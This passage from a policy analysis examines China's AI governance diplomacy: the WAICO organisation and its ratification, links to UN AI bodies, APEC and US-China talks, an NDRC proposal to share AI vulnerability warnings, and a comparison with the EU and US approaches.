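Xinhua's account of the organisation's priorities is consistent with this, and does not list safety as a separate priority. WAICO will first work on capacity-building through training, joint research and policy exchanges. Second, it will match countries that need AI products with those that supply them, and help members pursue AI Plus programmes suited to their own conditions. Third, it will support the UN and its agreements on digital technology.

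Xinhua adds that membership will not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. This reassurance probably made it easier for countries to sign. It also limits what WAICO can do about frontier risk, because members could disagree about whether a rule against deploying a dangerous model is a necessary constraint.

If WAICO affects safety, it would most likely be through standards. If it agreed on a test for medical chatbots, Tanzania's ministry could require developers to pass it, even though WAICO itself could not. The effect on safety would depend on what the test measured, and a standard modelled on China's chatbot standard would miss dangerous abilities.

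#### Ratification

On 4 November 2026, senior members of the NPCSC reviewed a draft decision to ratify the agreement signed in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026). The full committee approved it two days later. The decision is one sentence long and adds no conditions.

Three days after the vote, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify. Xinhua's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026) reported that he promised to put the organisation into actual operation, with a focus on practical cooperation with the Global South. His wording implies that WAICO did not yet have the staff and projects of a normal institution. When China ratified, the other 37 founding members had signed but not ratified, and many would need a vote in their own parliaments.

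The plan only requires officials to "promote the establishment" of WAICO, so China had largely carried out this clause within eight months. Few of the plan's other AI provisions have progressed as quickly, probably because Xi strongly backed the treaty and it required little of Chinese agencies.

### How WAICO relates to the United Nations

In August 2025, UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 set the terms for two new UN bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss policy.

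| Body | Main work | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | A yearly assessment of research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects | 40 members, in office since February |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discussion among all UN members | First meeting in Geneva in July; New York to follow in 2027 |
| WAICO | Training, projects, standards and open-source work among its members | 38 founding members; China has ratified |

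The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026. The United States asked for a recorded vote, and *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, from the UN's regional information office (UNRIC), reported an objection that the panel's mandate went too far. The panel can only assess existing research, and the dispute over even that mandate shows how hard it would be to create a UN body with power over companies.

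Delegates at the July meeting in Geneva discussed the panel's early work. According to the Fudan report, a more detailed report is due next year. The 2026 meetings therefore gave the UN a working procedure but no rules for developers.

In theory, WAICO could complement these bodies. For example, the panel might find that chatbots give unreliable medical advice in African languages, the Dialogue could put the problem on governments' agenda, and WAICO could pay for test questions in Swahili. Xinhua says the organisation will explore cooperation with the UN, which suggests no formal arrangement existed when the countries signed.

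But China's position has shifted. The 2023 initiative supported talks within the UN framework on an international institution to govern AI. WAICO is outside that framework and has its own members and headquarters. Guterres attended the signing, which gave WAICO some legitimacy, but it is not a UN agency.

WAICO is also in some tension with a statement by the BRICS countries, a group that includes China, Russia, Brazil and India. The statement, which the Fudan report cites, opposes fragmented and duplicate AI governance and puts the UN at the centre. WAICO's work on standards could duplicate that of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and the International Organization for Standardization. Its members would avoid this if they adopted those bodies' standards and focused on helping poorer countries apply them.

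### APEC and talks with the United States

A system of AI governance that leaves out the United States would miss many of the most capable models. APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies, includes both China and the United States. Xi promoted WAICO at the APEC leaders' meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025, where members also adopted an AI initiative for 2026 to 2030. China hosted the next leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026.

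APEC decides by consensus, and its declarations don't bind members. It can get American and Chinese officials to work on the same topics, such as skills or digital trade, but it cannot require a developer in either country to test a model.

Direct talks between China and the United States offer a better chance of agreement on severe risks. The two governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In Lima that November, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only one danger and provides no way to verify compliance, but it is specific enough that a breach would be clear if discovered.

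The rivalry between China and the United States over advanced chips makes broader agreement difficult. The Fudan report describes American policy as volatile, with repeated changes to the export rules for Nvidia's H200 chip, partly because US companies stood to lose billions of dollars in sales. An AI safety agreement that depended on chip policy could collapse the next time that policy changed.

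The report recommends that governments lower their ambitions and first seek agreement on cross-border problems such as disinformation, cyberattacks and the misuse of models. They could also keep data formats and evaluation tools compatible, which would require little sacrifice from either side. For the gravest risks, including systemic loss of control and AI attacks on power grids or financial systems, the report calls for clear red lines and rules for tracing who is responsible. It describes meetings between scholars as a way to ease tension when official channels stall. Scientists have held several such meetings on AI and terrorism and on AI-enabled cyberattacks, though their statements do not commit either government.

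### The NDRC's call to share warnings

The most specific recent Chinese proposal for international cooperation on AI safety came from the NDRC, China's planning ministry. At its press conference on 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng said that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world that year and that no company, industry or country could solve the problem alone. He called on countries to develop safety standards together and to coordinate on vulnerability notices, risk warnings and emergency response, according to 新浪财经's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026).

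Wang also said that a Chinese large model had recently helped handle an international security emergency, with good results. He did not identify the model or the incident in the reported remarks, so outsiders cannot judge how much the model contributed.

His proposals are close to the safety point in the 2025 Action Plan, which already called for sharing information about threats. But they come from a new speaker, and the NDRC's support suggests that the idea has backing beyond the diplomats. That support also puts the safety content missing from the plan's international clauses back into official policy, at least in speeches.

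Vulnerability notices would be valuable for open models. A hidden way to make a popular model ignore its instructions could affect a clinic in Dar es Salaam and a bank in São Paulo on the same day. If the engineers who found it had an agreed contact in each country, the clinic and the bank could disconnect the model before an attacker reached them.

China would have to adjust its own rules to take full part. Its 2021 regulations on software flaws bar people from sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A researcher in Hangzhou who found a flaw in an American model could therefore tell its developer but could not privately warn Tanzania's government. The regulations also require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days. Foreign governments may hesitate to join a system in which Chinese agencies learn of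 weaknesses early, because the same information helps both defenders and attackers.

Wang did not say which body would run the exchange. WAICO is one candidate, but with so few Western signatories it could not cover some of the most widely used models.

### How the plan compares with the EU and US approaches

The EU's AI Act (2024) is a law, while America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, is a policy document like China's plan. The Act is therefore bound to look stricter. The comparison is still useful because all three documents set out what a major power thinks AI rules are for, and each power hopes other countries will follow its approach.

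| | China's plan | EU AI Act | US AI Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The Party sets direction; ministries write most binding rules | The European Parliament and member governments passed the law; the Commission and national authorities enforce it | The White House directs federal agencies and seeks to reduce regulation; companies have wide freedom |
| Which risks count | Data abuse, deepfakes and privacy by name; other AI risks through life-cycle management | Health, safety and fundamental rights; systemic risks from the most capable general-purpose models | Mainly national security, including cyberattacks and weapons |
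| Open models | Faster growth of a global open-source ecosystem | Lighter paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk | Encouragement, partly to spread American technology |

#### Who sets the rules

A company can find most of its main duties in the EU's AI Act, though standards and guidance fill in the details. In China, it would have to look in the ministries' separate rules. The Chinese method lets officials respond quickly to a new product, as they did with AI companions, but gives companies and citizens fewer chances to object. The American plan relies on existing agencies, government purchasing and voluntary standards, and discourages states from passing rules that the White House considers burdensome.

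The difference in speed may be shrinking. The Fudan report notes that the EU has been cutting the AI Act's procedural burden, that Britain has delayed AI legislation, and that summits in Paris and India focused more on investment than on safety. China's plan fits the report's conclusion that development has become the main theme of national AI policy nearly everywhere.

#### Which risks count

China's plan differs most from the EU's AI Act on frontier risk. Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk. The EU's code of practice for such models covers the risk that they help people develop or use weapons of mass destruction, as well as loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. China's plan has no such threshold and mentions none of these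 dangers, although the country's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework covers several of them.

The US plan does name weapons and cyberattacks. It calls for a federal centre to test leading models for national security risks, but it doesn't require developers to pass a test before release. On these risks, it is more explicit than China's plan and much less binding than the EU's law.

China and the EU are closer on everyday harms. Both require labels on some AI-generated content and restrict manipulation. They differ on the state's own use of AI. The AI Act restricts some police uses of AI and bans certain kinds of social scoring, whereas China's plan promotes AI for public security and calls only for caution with large models in government.

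#### Open models

All three favour open models, for different reasons. The EU wants to spare researchers and small developers unnecessary work. In its plan, the US sees strategic value in having the world build on American models, and China's plan treats open-source technology as part of its cooperation with other countries.

None of them solves the problem of a model that becomes dangerous after release. The EU comes closest because it withdraws the main exemptions from open models with systemic risk, so their developers have to assess the danger before publishing the weights.

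### Inclusion or influence?

Chinese officials and commentators present these proposals as a way to correct an unfair system. The state newspaper Economic Daily argues in *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026) that developing countries are badly under-represented in AI governance and that rules remain fragmented. It cites China's ratification of the WAICO agreement within four months as proof of sincerity. China Daily's *China's AI governance plans hailed amid rising global regulatory challenges* (2026) reports that Chinese legal experts made a similar case at a Beijing conference in July.

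Most of this praise comes from state media and official bodies, but the complaint about representation has merit. Few African governments have had much say over the rules that American companies or European lawmakers write. Ten of them signed the WAICO agreement on the first day, which suggests that they want what it offers, or at least see little downside in joining. Free models are also a real benefit. According to Stanford AI Index figures cited in the Fudan report, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March 2026, so a country that builds on Chinese technology does not have to accept a much weaker product.

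Sceptics see China's proposals as a bid for influence. Outlook Business described the 2025 proposal as a test of whether Beijing can turn economic power into lasting influence over AI rules. The Fudan report supports this view to some extent, even though Chinese scholars wrote it. It says that China and the United States both try to establish their evaluation systems, compliance templates and risk categories at home, then attract other countries to them. By that account, WAICO's work on standards is partly a contest over whose templates Tanzania will use.

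China also has a commercial motive. One of WAICO's priorities is to match supply with demand, and China is the member with the most AI to supply. The Fudan report describes a Malaysian company that runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open model, and a Malaysian national laboratory that builds on a model from Zhipu. It presents both as examples of technological sovereignty because Malaysia keeps control of its data. It also warns that a country that joins one supplier's ecosystem may find it hard to leave. Malaysia gains a capable system now, but even with control of its data, it may face high costs if it later wants different chips.

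The claim that WAICO rivals other forums is less convincing so far. The most obvious competitor is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, and Canada, Japan and Israel have signed it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The two memberships barely overlap, and summaries of the WAICO agreement show no comparable focus on rights. But Georgia has signed both, and WAICO's terms leave members free to work with others, so a government could receive training through WAICO while accepting human rights obligations under the convention.

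The claim of *shared safety* has the least evidence. Signatories and a ratified treaty support the claim of inclusion, and the work programme makes China's commercial interest plain. The 2025 Action Plan includes a point on safety, the WAICO agreement lists it as an aim, and Wang has called for shared warnings, but there is no published procedure for telling Tanzania's health ministry that the model in its clinics has a dangerous flaw.
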